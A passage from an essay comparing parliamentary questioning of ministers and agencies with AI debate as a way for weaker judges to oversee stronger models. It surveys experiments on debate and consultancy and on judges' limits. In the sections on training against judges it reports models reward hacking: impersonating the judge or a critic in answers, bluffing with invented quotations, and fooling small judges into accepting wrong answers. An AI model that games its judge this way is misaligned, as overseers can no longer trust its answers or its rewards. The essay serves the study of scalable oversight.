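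On 26 April, less than a day after the denial, Rudd told the Commons that immigration officials had used local targets to manage performance. A December 2015 inspection report had already mentioned a target for voluntary departures. The Guardian then published a leaked 2017 memo that mentioned a target of 12,800 enforced returns. Its author had copied it to Rudd's office, though Rudd said she hadn't seen it. She resigned on 29 April, saying she had inadvertently misled the committee.

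Moreton gave Cooper a specific question to ask and a reason to doubt the answer. But her testimony only contradicted Rudd's, and it took documents to show that Moreton was right. Rudd's clear reply also helped. If she had avoided the question, as ministers often do at question time, by talking about the importance of enforcing immigration law, journalists would have had no claim to disprove. Other ministers may have learned from her resignation to give vaguer answers.

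Rudd's mistake also doesn't fit the economic models in which the speaker knows the facts and chooses what to reveal. An official review later concluded that civil servants hadn't supported her properly over the hearing. Questioning a minister can therefore expose what they don't know about their own department, which is useful but different from catching a lie.

### The Post Office and Horizon

A well-informed opposing witness isn't always enough. From 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon for the subpostmasters who ran its local branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible and prosecuted hundreds of them for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

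On 3 February 2015 the Commons Business, Innovation and Skills Committee heard from both sides in a single session. The witnesses included Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, and Ian Henderson of Second Sight, the forensic accountants the Post Office had hired to look into the complaints. Henderson told MPs that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files his firm needed. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, said it had seen no evidence of miscarriages of justice.

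The Post Office had in fact received a serious warning in July 2013, when a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. Whatever Vennells knew of this advice, the MPs didn't know about it, so they couldn't ask her to explain it.

The courts uncovered more. Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Clarke's advice came to light during appeals in 2020, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. A public inquiry gained legal powers to compel evidence that June. Its lawyers questioned Vennells for three days in May 2024, with her emails in front of her. In one, written four days before the 2015 hearing, she had asked colleagues whether anyone could access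 Horizon remotely and said she needed to be able to say no.

Moreton and Henderson both contradicted the organisation under scrutiny, with very different results. Anyone could check Moreton's claim against a published report, and someone inside the government leaked a memo. The files needed to test Henderson's suspicions belonged to the Post Office, and MPs had one session to deal with a dispute that later took a judge months.

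The inquiry had legal powers, specialist lawyers, a vast number of documents and several years. We can't tell from this case which of these mattered most. The inquiry also had an easier task than the committee in one respect, because by 2024 the High Court had ruled against the Post Office and nobody could gain much by defending Horizon.

### What these cases can show

All three cases are famous because the truth eventually came out, so they can't show how often questioning works. When a committee accepts a false answer and nobody ever corrects it, there is no scandal to study. Horizon nearly ended that way, and the failure of the 2015 hearing came to light only because the subpostmasters went to court.

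These cases can rule out some simple claims. Horizon shows that hearing from both sides doesn't guarantee disclosure, even when one witness is an expert. Watergate shows that a major disclosure doesn't require a public confrontation.

It is harder to say which part of each process was essential. Butterfield might have answered Sanders's question just as frankly without the preceding three hours. But the staff probably would not have interviewed him without the chart, and the White House's account made the question much harder to evade. In each case, the decisive evidence was something other people could check, such as a tape, a memo or a legal opinion, and testimony mattered most when it revealed that such evidence existed.

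### Do agencies repeat the failings that hearings examine?

A better test needs many cases, including failings that no committee looked at. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) compares failings that committees looked at with failings they did not. An earlier version from 2017 describes the data as 14,431 criticisms of US federal agencies made between 1991 and 2012. Most came from inspectors general, who audit agencies from within. The rest came from lists of management problems by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, and from editorials in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

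Feinstein labelled each criticism with the agency concerned and one of 42 subjects, such as procurement or lax regulation. Feinstein then checked whether Congress held an oversight hearing on the same agency and subject within 12 months, and whether any of the four sources criticised the agency on that subject again during the following year.

Just comparing failings that had hearings with those that didn't would be misleading, because some problems are easier to fix. Feinstein illustrates this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. After faulty Firestone tyres caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 ordering the agency to collect accident data and require warning systems for underinflated tyres. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised how the agency was carrying out the law, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month.

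| | Members raised it at the hearing | Members didn't press the agency to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency fixed it | Late system for collecting accident data | Lack of peer review for decisions about recalls |
| Problem continued | Late rule on tyre-pressure warnings | Cost overruns |

The agency finished the first phase of the data system within nine months of the hearing. But it still had no valid rule on tyre-pressure warnings more than two and a half years later, partly because a court had thrown out its first attempt. The agency introduced peer review, which was cheap, without any pressure from Congress.

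To make a fairer comparison, Feinstein paired each failing that had a hearing with one that didn't. Both had to concern the same subject and occur in the same two-year Congress. A computer program found the closest match on nine other factors, including how often newspapers had criticised the agency and how far the agency, the committee and the House differed politically.

With a congressional hearing, 33.3% of failings reappeared the following year, compared with 40.9% without one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. The estimated reduction was similar whether or not the president's party controlled the House. For the most politically contested subjects it was 14.6%, but this could be due to chance.

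A failing "reappeared" if one of the sources criticised the same agency again on the same broad subject. This does not reliably show whether the original problem came back. If an inspector general criticised one badly run contract in March and a different one the following year, that would count as a repeat. It would also count as a success if the original problem continued but the inspector turned to other subjects.

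### Committees choose what to examine

Matching controls only for differences the researcher has measured, and Feinstein acknowledges having no measure of how much a failing mattered to donors, interest groups or individual legislators.

Committees may also prefer cases they can win. A committee can criticise an agency on its own, but it needs the rest of Congress to pass a law punishing the agency. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when a committee was politically closer to the full chamber. That closeness makes the threat of a new law more believable, so agencies may have been readier to give way in those cases. The 18.5% figure is therefore an estimate for the failings that committees chose to examine, and hearings on randomly chosen failings might achieve less.

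Party loyalty affects the choice too. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, while the presidency passed from Donald Trump, a Republican, to Joe Biden, a Democrat, in January 2021. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, counted 405 House hearings on the executive branch in 2019–2020 and 323 in 2021–2022. The House held fewer hearings of all kinds in the second period, so the share on the executive branch fell only from 22% to 19%. Letters demanding information from the executive fell by about two-thirds, although the pandemic had pushed up the number in 2020.

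### Do hearings reduce wasted money?

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) avoids some of these problems by studying improper payments, a failing that both parties want to reduce and that agencies measure in dollars. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as when Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, pays for a powered wheelchair without proper authorisation. Some are fraud, while others just lack the right paperwork. Improper payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year.

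Ban and Hill collected agencies' improper payment rates between 2000 and 2021 and noted when each agency had sent a witness to a hearing on the subject. Their main model has four parts:

improper payment rate = the agency's usual level + the general level that year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since the last hearing)

The first part removes lasting differences between agencies, and the second removes anything that affects all of them at once, such as a new law. The number β (beta) measures how the rate changes in the year of a hearing, and γ (gamma) measures how much it changes with each year after that.

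They found that after a hearing, the improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for whole agencies and about 0.17 points a year for individual programmes. In 2021 a federal highways programme made $697 million in improper payments out of $49 billion. Lowering its rate by 0.2 points would save about $99 million and leave almost $600 million in improper payments.

In the year of the hearing, however, the rate was about 0.6 points higher, although this estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think agencies were probably finding more of the errors they had already been making. An agency estimates its rate by checking a sample of payments the year after it makes them, so a hearing can lead officials to check past payments more carefully. The Department of Health and Human Services told Congress that stricter requirements can also raise the rate at first, while people get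 used to them.

The estimated size of the later decline depends heavily on the method. When Ban and Hill looked for a single lasting drop instead of a gradual one, they found that rates after a hearing were 1.5 points lower on average, a much bigger effect than in their main result. Another method, which avoids comparing agencies with others that have already had hearings, showed no substantial effect, but with a wide margin of error. Hearings probably help a little, but the exact figure is unreliable.

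The selection problem seems smaller here than in Feinstein's study, because earlier changes in an agency's rate didn't predict whether a committee would call that agency, and committees receive the figures at least a year late. Ban and Hill still can't rule out that committees picked agencies that were about to change.

Congress held about 80 hearings on improper payments between 2003 and 2021, and passed several laws. Even so, the average improper payment rate across programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. It fell from around 5% to 3.75% between 2009 and 2013, after a presidential order and a new law, but then rose again. The programmes that had to report changed over the period, so the averages don't cover the same programmes each year.

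### Why both studies can be right

An 18.5% reduction sounds much larger than one of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points because the first is measured as a share of the problem and the second as a share of all spending. If a programme's rate fell by 0.17 points a year for five years, it would end up 0.85 points lower, a drop of about 14% of the 2021 average. The decline might not last that long, but if it did, the two results would be fairly close.

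The studies also measure success differently. Feinstein looks at whether a particular complaint comes back, while Ban and Hill measure the total amount that goes wrong. An agency could fix the wheelchair payments that a committee complained about and still lose far more money to errors that nobody had mentioned. The fix would count as a complete success in Feinstein's data but barely show up in Ban and Hill's.

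The rise to 5.9% shows that hearings were too weak to solve the problem, even though auditors had documented it in detail and both parties agreed on the goal. They may still have helped, because other things were pushing the rate up and it might have risen further without hearings. As Ban and Hill point out, Congress already had plenty of information. Bringing out more wouldn't necessarily have changed much.

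Both studies may also miss part of the benefit. Every agency knows that a committee could call it next year, and may behave better as a result. Comparing agencies that had hearings with those that didn't can't reveal this effect, because it applies to both groups. The studies estimate what one more hearing achieves, which could be much less than the value of having hearings at all.

### Finding the truth once, or changing behaviour

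AI debate can be used to check a single answer or to train a system. Sanders's question to Butterfield resembles checking an answer, because it brought out one decisive fact and it didn't matter whether Butterfield testified again. The results from Feinstein and from Ban and Hill are more relevant to training, which is meant to change later behaviour.

A method can uncover what happened without improving later behavior. The Watergate tapes settled what Nixon had said, but they also gave later presidents an obvious reason not to record themselves. Similarly, a debater that keeps losing because its opponent catches its errors could learn to make fewer errors, or to make errors that are harder to catch. The opponent would report fewer errors in both cases, so a drop in criticism is ambiguous in AI training, as it is in Feinstein's data.

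Scrutiny can also improve behaviour while uncovering very little. If an AI system has learned that false claims lose debates, most of its debates may expose no false claims. A developer who judged debate by the number of lies it exposed would then wrongly think it was useless, because that count leaves out the lies it prevented.

If a committee punished an agency for the temporary rise in improper payments it reported after a hearing, the agency would learn to stop looking for errors. Similarly, an AI system that admits a mistake in a zero-sum debate will usually lose the round, so training may discourage admissions its supervisors would want.

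An agency may go years between hearings on the same subject, and different officials may attend the next one. An AI debater in training gets a verdict after every debate, so its behaviour could change far more than improper payments did, for better or worse. Developers can at least find out which by setting aside questions with known answers and testing how truthfully the trained system answers them without an opponent. Ban and Hill, by contrast, had to rely on agencies to audit themselves.

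## What must a judge be able to do for debate to help?

The judge in an AI debate has to decide which side is right, as well as recognise evasive answers. Researchers can measure how often judges pick the right side by using questions with known answers. Judges should at least be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI system argues for an answer. Ideally, they should also be more accurate than they would be alone.

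### Experiments that hid the evidence

In early experiments, the debaters had read a long story, and the judge had to answer questions about it without full access to the text. Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried this twice in 2022 with human debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one round of argument nor two made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with experienced debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% with consultancy.

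Khan, Hughes and colleagues then replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). A strong model acting as judge answered 75.6% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the story. Judging was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and more accurate after either than with the question alone, but debate made up only part of the accuracy lost by not reading the story.

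When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, an honest debater may win easily by quoting the right passage. MPs are similarly short of information when a ministry holds the documents. A very capable AI system might instead reason better than its judge, even when both have the same information. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, and it beat unaided judgement when debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. But on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden, debate helped a weaker judge only slightly or not at all.

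In another test, the AI system chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge found the system equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also slightly more of the right ones.

### Judges who can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer explained its answer to the judge with no critic.

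Neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. This makes consultancy harder to beat than in most of the earlier experiments.

The scores below are macro-F1, which the evasion contest also used. If a proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but scores only 0.38. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.

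| Task | Judge | Problems it solves alone | Score after consultancy | Score after debate | Checked the answer itself during debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 53% |

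Debate clearly helped three judges and made no measurable difference to the other two. A judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain this split. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but became very good at judging other models' solutions once it had a critic. gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems, but debate didn't help it judge solutions.

The researchers suggest that debate helps only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can by reading the answer alone, though this is just one of the conditions. For gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had no useful information to add.

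The judge must also check what the critic says. gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. When there was a critic, it tended to summarise both sides' arguments and choose between them. Neither requirement was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

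Where debate worked, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In training, it is more valuable to prevent wrong approvals than wrong rejections, because rewarding a model for a wrong answer teaches it to give more like it. Good critics gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that would make a program fail.

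Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the judges that benefited from debate, verdicts based only on the answer and this message matched verdicts based on the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the programming experiments, adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the improvement came from an independent check and not just from more computing or argument.

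### Is the judge only repeating the critic?

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three sets of mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* They now describe a capability floor, a level of judge ability below which debate doesn't help. Judges below it summarise arguments instead of checking them, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of task and models.

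The minimum ability a judge needs seems to depend on the subject. gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from debate on programming, but on mathematics it was five percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. In mathematics, it scored 0.75 both after debate and when it read only the answer, compared with 0.68 after consultancy. The proposer's explanations in consultancy had persuaded it to accept bad answers, and debate only prevented that.

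Even the more capable judges may depend too much on the critic. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the apparent judging is probably rubber-stamping.

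That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the same judge checked the answer in 98% of its correct verdicts. But that figure doesn't cover its wrong verdicts, and a judge can go through the steps of a check and still agree with the critic. In the successful pairs, judges scored within three points of the critic. A judge like this adds little of its own, which is safe only if the critic is honest.

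Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, made a related objection in a comment on the update. He argued that a critic who is free to agree works more like a grading assistant than an opponent, and he thinks scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial case. He also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because consultancy leads judges to approve too many answers.

Elasky replied that debate raised plain accuracy by about 11 points over consultancy on the logic puzzles. For the stronger Qwen pair, the gain was 7.6 points on programming and 2.5 on mathematics. The benefit is real, though sometimes modest. Elasky agreed that the format isn't adversarial.

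### When debaters learn to beat the judge

The models in those experiments had no training in how to fool their judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when models do have such training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it based on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers.

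Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards rose while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to also play the critic, rewarding it for getting the judge to reject the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's solutions peaked at 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained with the answer key. The larger benefit was that their accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. These results depended on a word limit for the critic, which otherwise learned to win by writing at length.

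To test a weaker judge, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could check almost nothing. The critic learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge became more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge.

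Replies made no difference for the normal judge, which fits the finding that most of the gain comes from the first critique. A judge may need replies only when it can't test a criticism itself, such as when it has to rely on the other side to point out that a quotation is fake. But replies didn't help the weak judges in Elasky's experiments either, perhaps because the critics weren't trained to persuade and so bluffed less.

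### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues point out that their judges knew nothing about the stories and had no strong views on them. Voters and legislators usually do have views, and so will people who judge AI systems on contested questions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either two opposed AI debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

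Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The advantage of debate was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was under five points, which could be due to chance. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, because someone can hold the mainstream view and still be wrong about a specific finding.

Debate mainly protected judges from being talked out of the truth. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for a false answer to judges in this group who had started out right, only 39.5% of them kept the right answer.

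There is less evidence that debate changes the minds of judges who are already confident. Judges who were wrong and highly confident corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges who were wrong but unsure corrected themselves in 62% of debates.

### People improved and most models didn't

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people, designed to separate the effect of a debate from what judges already believed.

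The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. One false belief was that supersonic airliners had never existed. Someone who believes this is likely to get narrower questions wrong, for instance by thinking that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted aircraft that were already flying. They arranged each group so that about half its members held the true belief and half the false one.

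Each judge answered a narrow question, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Nobody judged more than one debate, so judges couldn't apply lessons from earlier ones. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. About half the judges started with each belief, so the researchers could measure how often debates corrected judges who had been wrong and how often they misled those who had been right.

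Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started below 50%, so even judges who picked a new answer at random would have improved on average. That could explain about half the gain, but random answers wouldn't have taken the group above 50%. More than 40% of judges were still wrong after the debate.

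The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Of the people who read debates in this experiment, including some who went on to discuss them in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and might lead them to wrong answers.

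To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of questions right before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions conflicted, because they told these models to answer from an assigned point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. The results without these instructions are better evidence about models as judges, and they don't support the paper's title as a general rule.

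The human results are more encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. Judges chose between two factual statements, neither of which required a long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have subject experts verify them.

### When the judge trusts the machine

Judges can also be biased towards the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants rated both possible answers, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

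GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who saw its answer and did their own research were right on 74%, so they were no more accurate than if they had accepted its answer. For half the participants, GPT-4 also suggested points to research, and this group scored 73%.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many took their failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts reviewed the research suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

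A short debate didn't solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73%. Longer debates might do better, but these experiments didn't test them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model before answering. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises scores without anyone detecting an error, and it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the judge about everything.

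These results mean that debate has to pass a harder test than most experiments have set. In those experiments, consultants are wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers to them does badly. A real AI system may be right 95% of the time, and its judge will know this. To be useful, debate has to help that judge find the 5% of answers that are wrong.

### Legislators as judges

Legislators can't easily take tests like these, because they often never learn the true answer. The best evidence about their abilities comes from what they do when they gain or lose expert help.

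In 1995 the House cut its committee staff by about a third, as Republicans had promised in their 1994 election manifesto, the Contract with America. It also closed the Office of Technology Assessment that year. Afterwards, the two committees that had relied most on the office called relatively fewer researchers as witnesses.

If Ban, Park and You are right that these committees no longer knew which scientists to ask, a judge's own knowledge and an expert critic work together, and neither can simply replace the other. The evidence covers only two committees, and it measures who testified, not whether members reached better conclusions.

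Ian Henderson was a knowledgeable critic at the 2015 hearing on the Post Office's Horizon system, but the MPs could not test his warning. They could do little more than weigh one witness's word against another's, much as gpt-oss-20B did with its critic.

The senators on the Watergate committee, by contrast, had investigators to do the checking for them. How well a legislator can judge testimony therefore depends on their staff as well as their own ability. An MP with a few general assistants may be unable to check testimony as thoroughly as a committee with specialist investigators.

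An audit finding helps legislators in much the same way that the critic's first message helps a judge. An auditor studies an agency in depth and gives legislators a specific finding, which they can question officials about without redoing the audit. Legislators also risk accepting the finding without scrutiny, which is reasonable only if the auditor is independent of the agency.

### Four capacities

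First, a judge must be able to check a claim. In Elasky's experiments, the judges that gained from debate usually worked through the answer themselves, while those that gained nothing often stopped doing so when a critic appeared.

A judge who can check only a few claims can make worse decisions than one who can check none, according to the LessWrong post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. In the test it describes, the judge could ask another model up to five times whether a text supported something a debater had said. One possible reason for the worse decisions is that a dishonest debater makes many true statements on the way to a false conclusion, and a judge who confirms two of them may then trust a third claim without checking it. A judge needs to check the claim that the answer depends on.

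The judge also has to keep the original question in mind. Rogers and Norton's viewers remembered the question far better after a dodge when its text stayed on the screen. Language models always have the text, but they can lose track of the question in another way. In the logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, errors came mostly from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem. For example, a judge might start from the proposed rule and ask whether it seems sensible, instead of asking whether it solves the puzzle.

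Evidence must also be able to change the judge's mind. In Park's model, no testimony could affect a fully biased decision-maker, and Rahman's most confident judges were the least likely to correct a mistake after a debate. But a judge doesn't have to be neutral. The people in Carro's experiment improved as a group even though about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself either. Recchia's participants were unsure about surgery and Lojban, and they responded by trusting the AI system. It would make sense for judges to record their own view before they see the AI system's answer so that they can notice when they are deferring, although Recchia's participants did this and still deferred.

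Finally, a judge must know enough about the subject to follow a check through, but need not know enough to find the answer alone. Gemini 3 Flash shows how large the gap between following a check and finding the answer can be. General ability also helps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models were better judges of debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

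A judge's lack of knowledge becomes more dangerous once a system trains against that judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to convince various judges that their answers to school mathematics problems were right, with no critic involved. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. When the smallest model trained against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 45% to 99%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. The larger judge also accepted a solution from another model that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

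## Which rules of procedure make answers informative?

Even a capable judge depends on procedure, because the rules determine how long anyone can press a point and what they can check it against. Legislatures have tried many rules, and most have a rough counterpart in AI debate. The table ranks five of them from best to least supported.

| Rule in a legislature | Counterpart in AI debate | Evidence that it helps |
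|---|---|---|
| Access to documents | Quotations that software has checked | Related AI experiments, plus several cases |
| Long questioning with follow-ups | More rounds, with limits on length | Mixed results in AI experiments; comparisons between parliamentary sessions that differ in other ways too |
| Penalties for misleading | Losing the debate, or a penalty in training | One case only, and an AI training run in which a penalty backfired |
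| A duty to answer | A judge who counts a non-answer against the debater | One case only, told by the Speaker who enforced the duty |
| Cross-examination on earlier statements | Questions to a saved copy of the debater | Reasoning only in AI debate; cases only in legislatures |

Keeping the question on the screen, which Rogers and Norton tested in a controlled experiment, has more direct support than any of the five.

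### Speaking time and follow-up questions

In a US House hearing, each committee member normally gets five minutes with a witness, including the time the witness spends answering. A witness who talks for three minutes uses up most of the member's turn. The next member often belongs to the other party and may change the subject. House rules let a committee vote to give chosen members, or its staff lawyers, up to an hour in total with a witness, split equally between the parties.

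The Watergate investigation shows what longer questioning allows. Committee staff questioned Alexander Butterfield for about three hours, the length of 36 five-minute turns, before they asked about recordings. We can't tell from this case how much the extra time contributed.

The UK offers a closer comparison, because the same prime minister faces both short and long questioning. Since 2002, prime ministers have also answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other Commons committees. *The shifting landscape of prime ministerial accountability to parliament* (Kelso, Bennister and Larkin, 2016) examines the transcripts of 30 of these sessions with Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and David Cameron, and draws on a dozen interviews with committee members from 2007.

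The first session lasted two and a half hours. Blair answered 123 questions from 23 MPs, so each MP averaged about six and a half minutes, hardly more than a member of the US House gets. The subjects ranged from the war on terror to homeopathy on the health service. Members later watched the recording to work out what had gone wrong. They cut the number of topics, prepared in small teams, and eventually limited each session to between 8 and 12 questioners.

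Under Cameron, the House of Commons Liaison Committee's sessions with the prime minister became shorter and more frequent, at 90 minutes three times a year. Keir Starmer's session in December 2025 also lasted 90 minutes, according to the committee's *The work of the Prime Minister* (2025). The Institute for Government says the committee now picks three or four topics for each session, and a few chairs question the prime minister in depth on each.

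The longer format brought out reasoning that Prime Minister's Questions rarely brings out. Kelso and colleagues found that Blair had to explain at length why he had chosen particular public service reforms, and that questions to Brown revealed weaknesses in his ideas about the constitution. Cameron said preparing for the sessions made him check what was happening in the areas they covered. But most of the members interviewed in 2007 were disappointed with what they had achieved. "We never laid a glove on him," one said of Blair, and another complained that he just talked at them.

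Prime ministers seem to find the short format of Prime Minister's Questions harder than Liaison Committee sessions. Blair's memoirs describe Prime Minister's Questions as terrifying and don't mention the committee sessions. When the committee's chair told Cameron that its purpose was quite different from question time, he replied, "That's a relief." Yet Blair also thought it was a myth that Prime Minister's Questions was a great way to hold a prime minister to account, because the people asking weren't interested in the answers. He was afraid of losing a contest, which a prime minister can do without revealing any information.

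Extra time probably helps most when one questioner uses it to stay on one point. An account from Canterbury Christ Church University describes Yvette Cooper pressing Theresa May on immigration figures at the Liaison Committee. Cooper could keep returning to the same line of questioning, and May had to engage with her without the comforts of the Commons chamber.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, though. The committee gave Blair its themes two weeks before the first session, no rival party leader takes part, and the sessions get less news coverage. Kelso and colleagues also didn't code the answers, so there is no Liaison Committee reply rate to compare with those for Prime Minister's Questions and broadcast interviews.

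Giving more time to the person answering may not make answers more informative. Nevrkla (2017), in *Evasion and hedging in the language of parliamentary Question Time*, compared two days of questions in the House of Commons with three days in the Australian House of Representatives, where each answer has a time limit. Answers averaged 84 words in Britain and 335 in Australia. Australian ministers often answered the question and then spent the rest of their time attacking the opposition. They used 1.10 evasions per exchange, compared with 0.84 in Britain.

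Evasion made the answer less informative in 40% of the 48 Australian exchanges and 50% of the 119 British ones, but these samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Long answers seem to leave room for attacks without clearly making the answer itself worse, though they take up time that could go to another question.

Some formats allow no follow-ups. As prime minister, Boris Johnson introduced a "People's PMQs", in which he chose among questions sent in by the public. Shephard and Braby thought it had a negligible chance of holding him to account. They didn't measure this, but a prime minister who picks the questions and faces no follow-ups has little reason to pick hard ones.

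In AI debate, a follow-up question corresponds to another round of argument. Experiments have mostly found that later rounds add little to the opponent's first criticism, but they helped when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited a judge so much that it could check almost nothing. These results can be reconciled with the parliamentary evidence, because an MP who is missing a fact has to keep asking for it, while a critic who can see an entire solution can explain its flaw in one message. Later rounds should therefore be most useful when one side has information that the other lacks.

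Limits on length may matter more than the number of rounds. In the same training experiments, a critic with no word limit learned to win by writing at length. Australian ministers can similarly fill the available time with attacks.

### A duty to answer

Follow-up questions only work if the witness eventually answers. In New Zealand, ministers must give "an answer that seeks to address the question asked" if they can do so consistently with the public interest. The current version of this rule, Standing Order 396, also requires replies to be concise and to keep to the subject (Parliament of South Australia, 2022).

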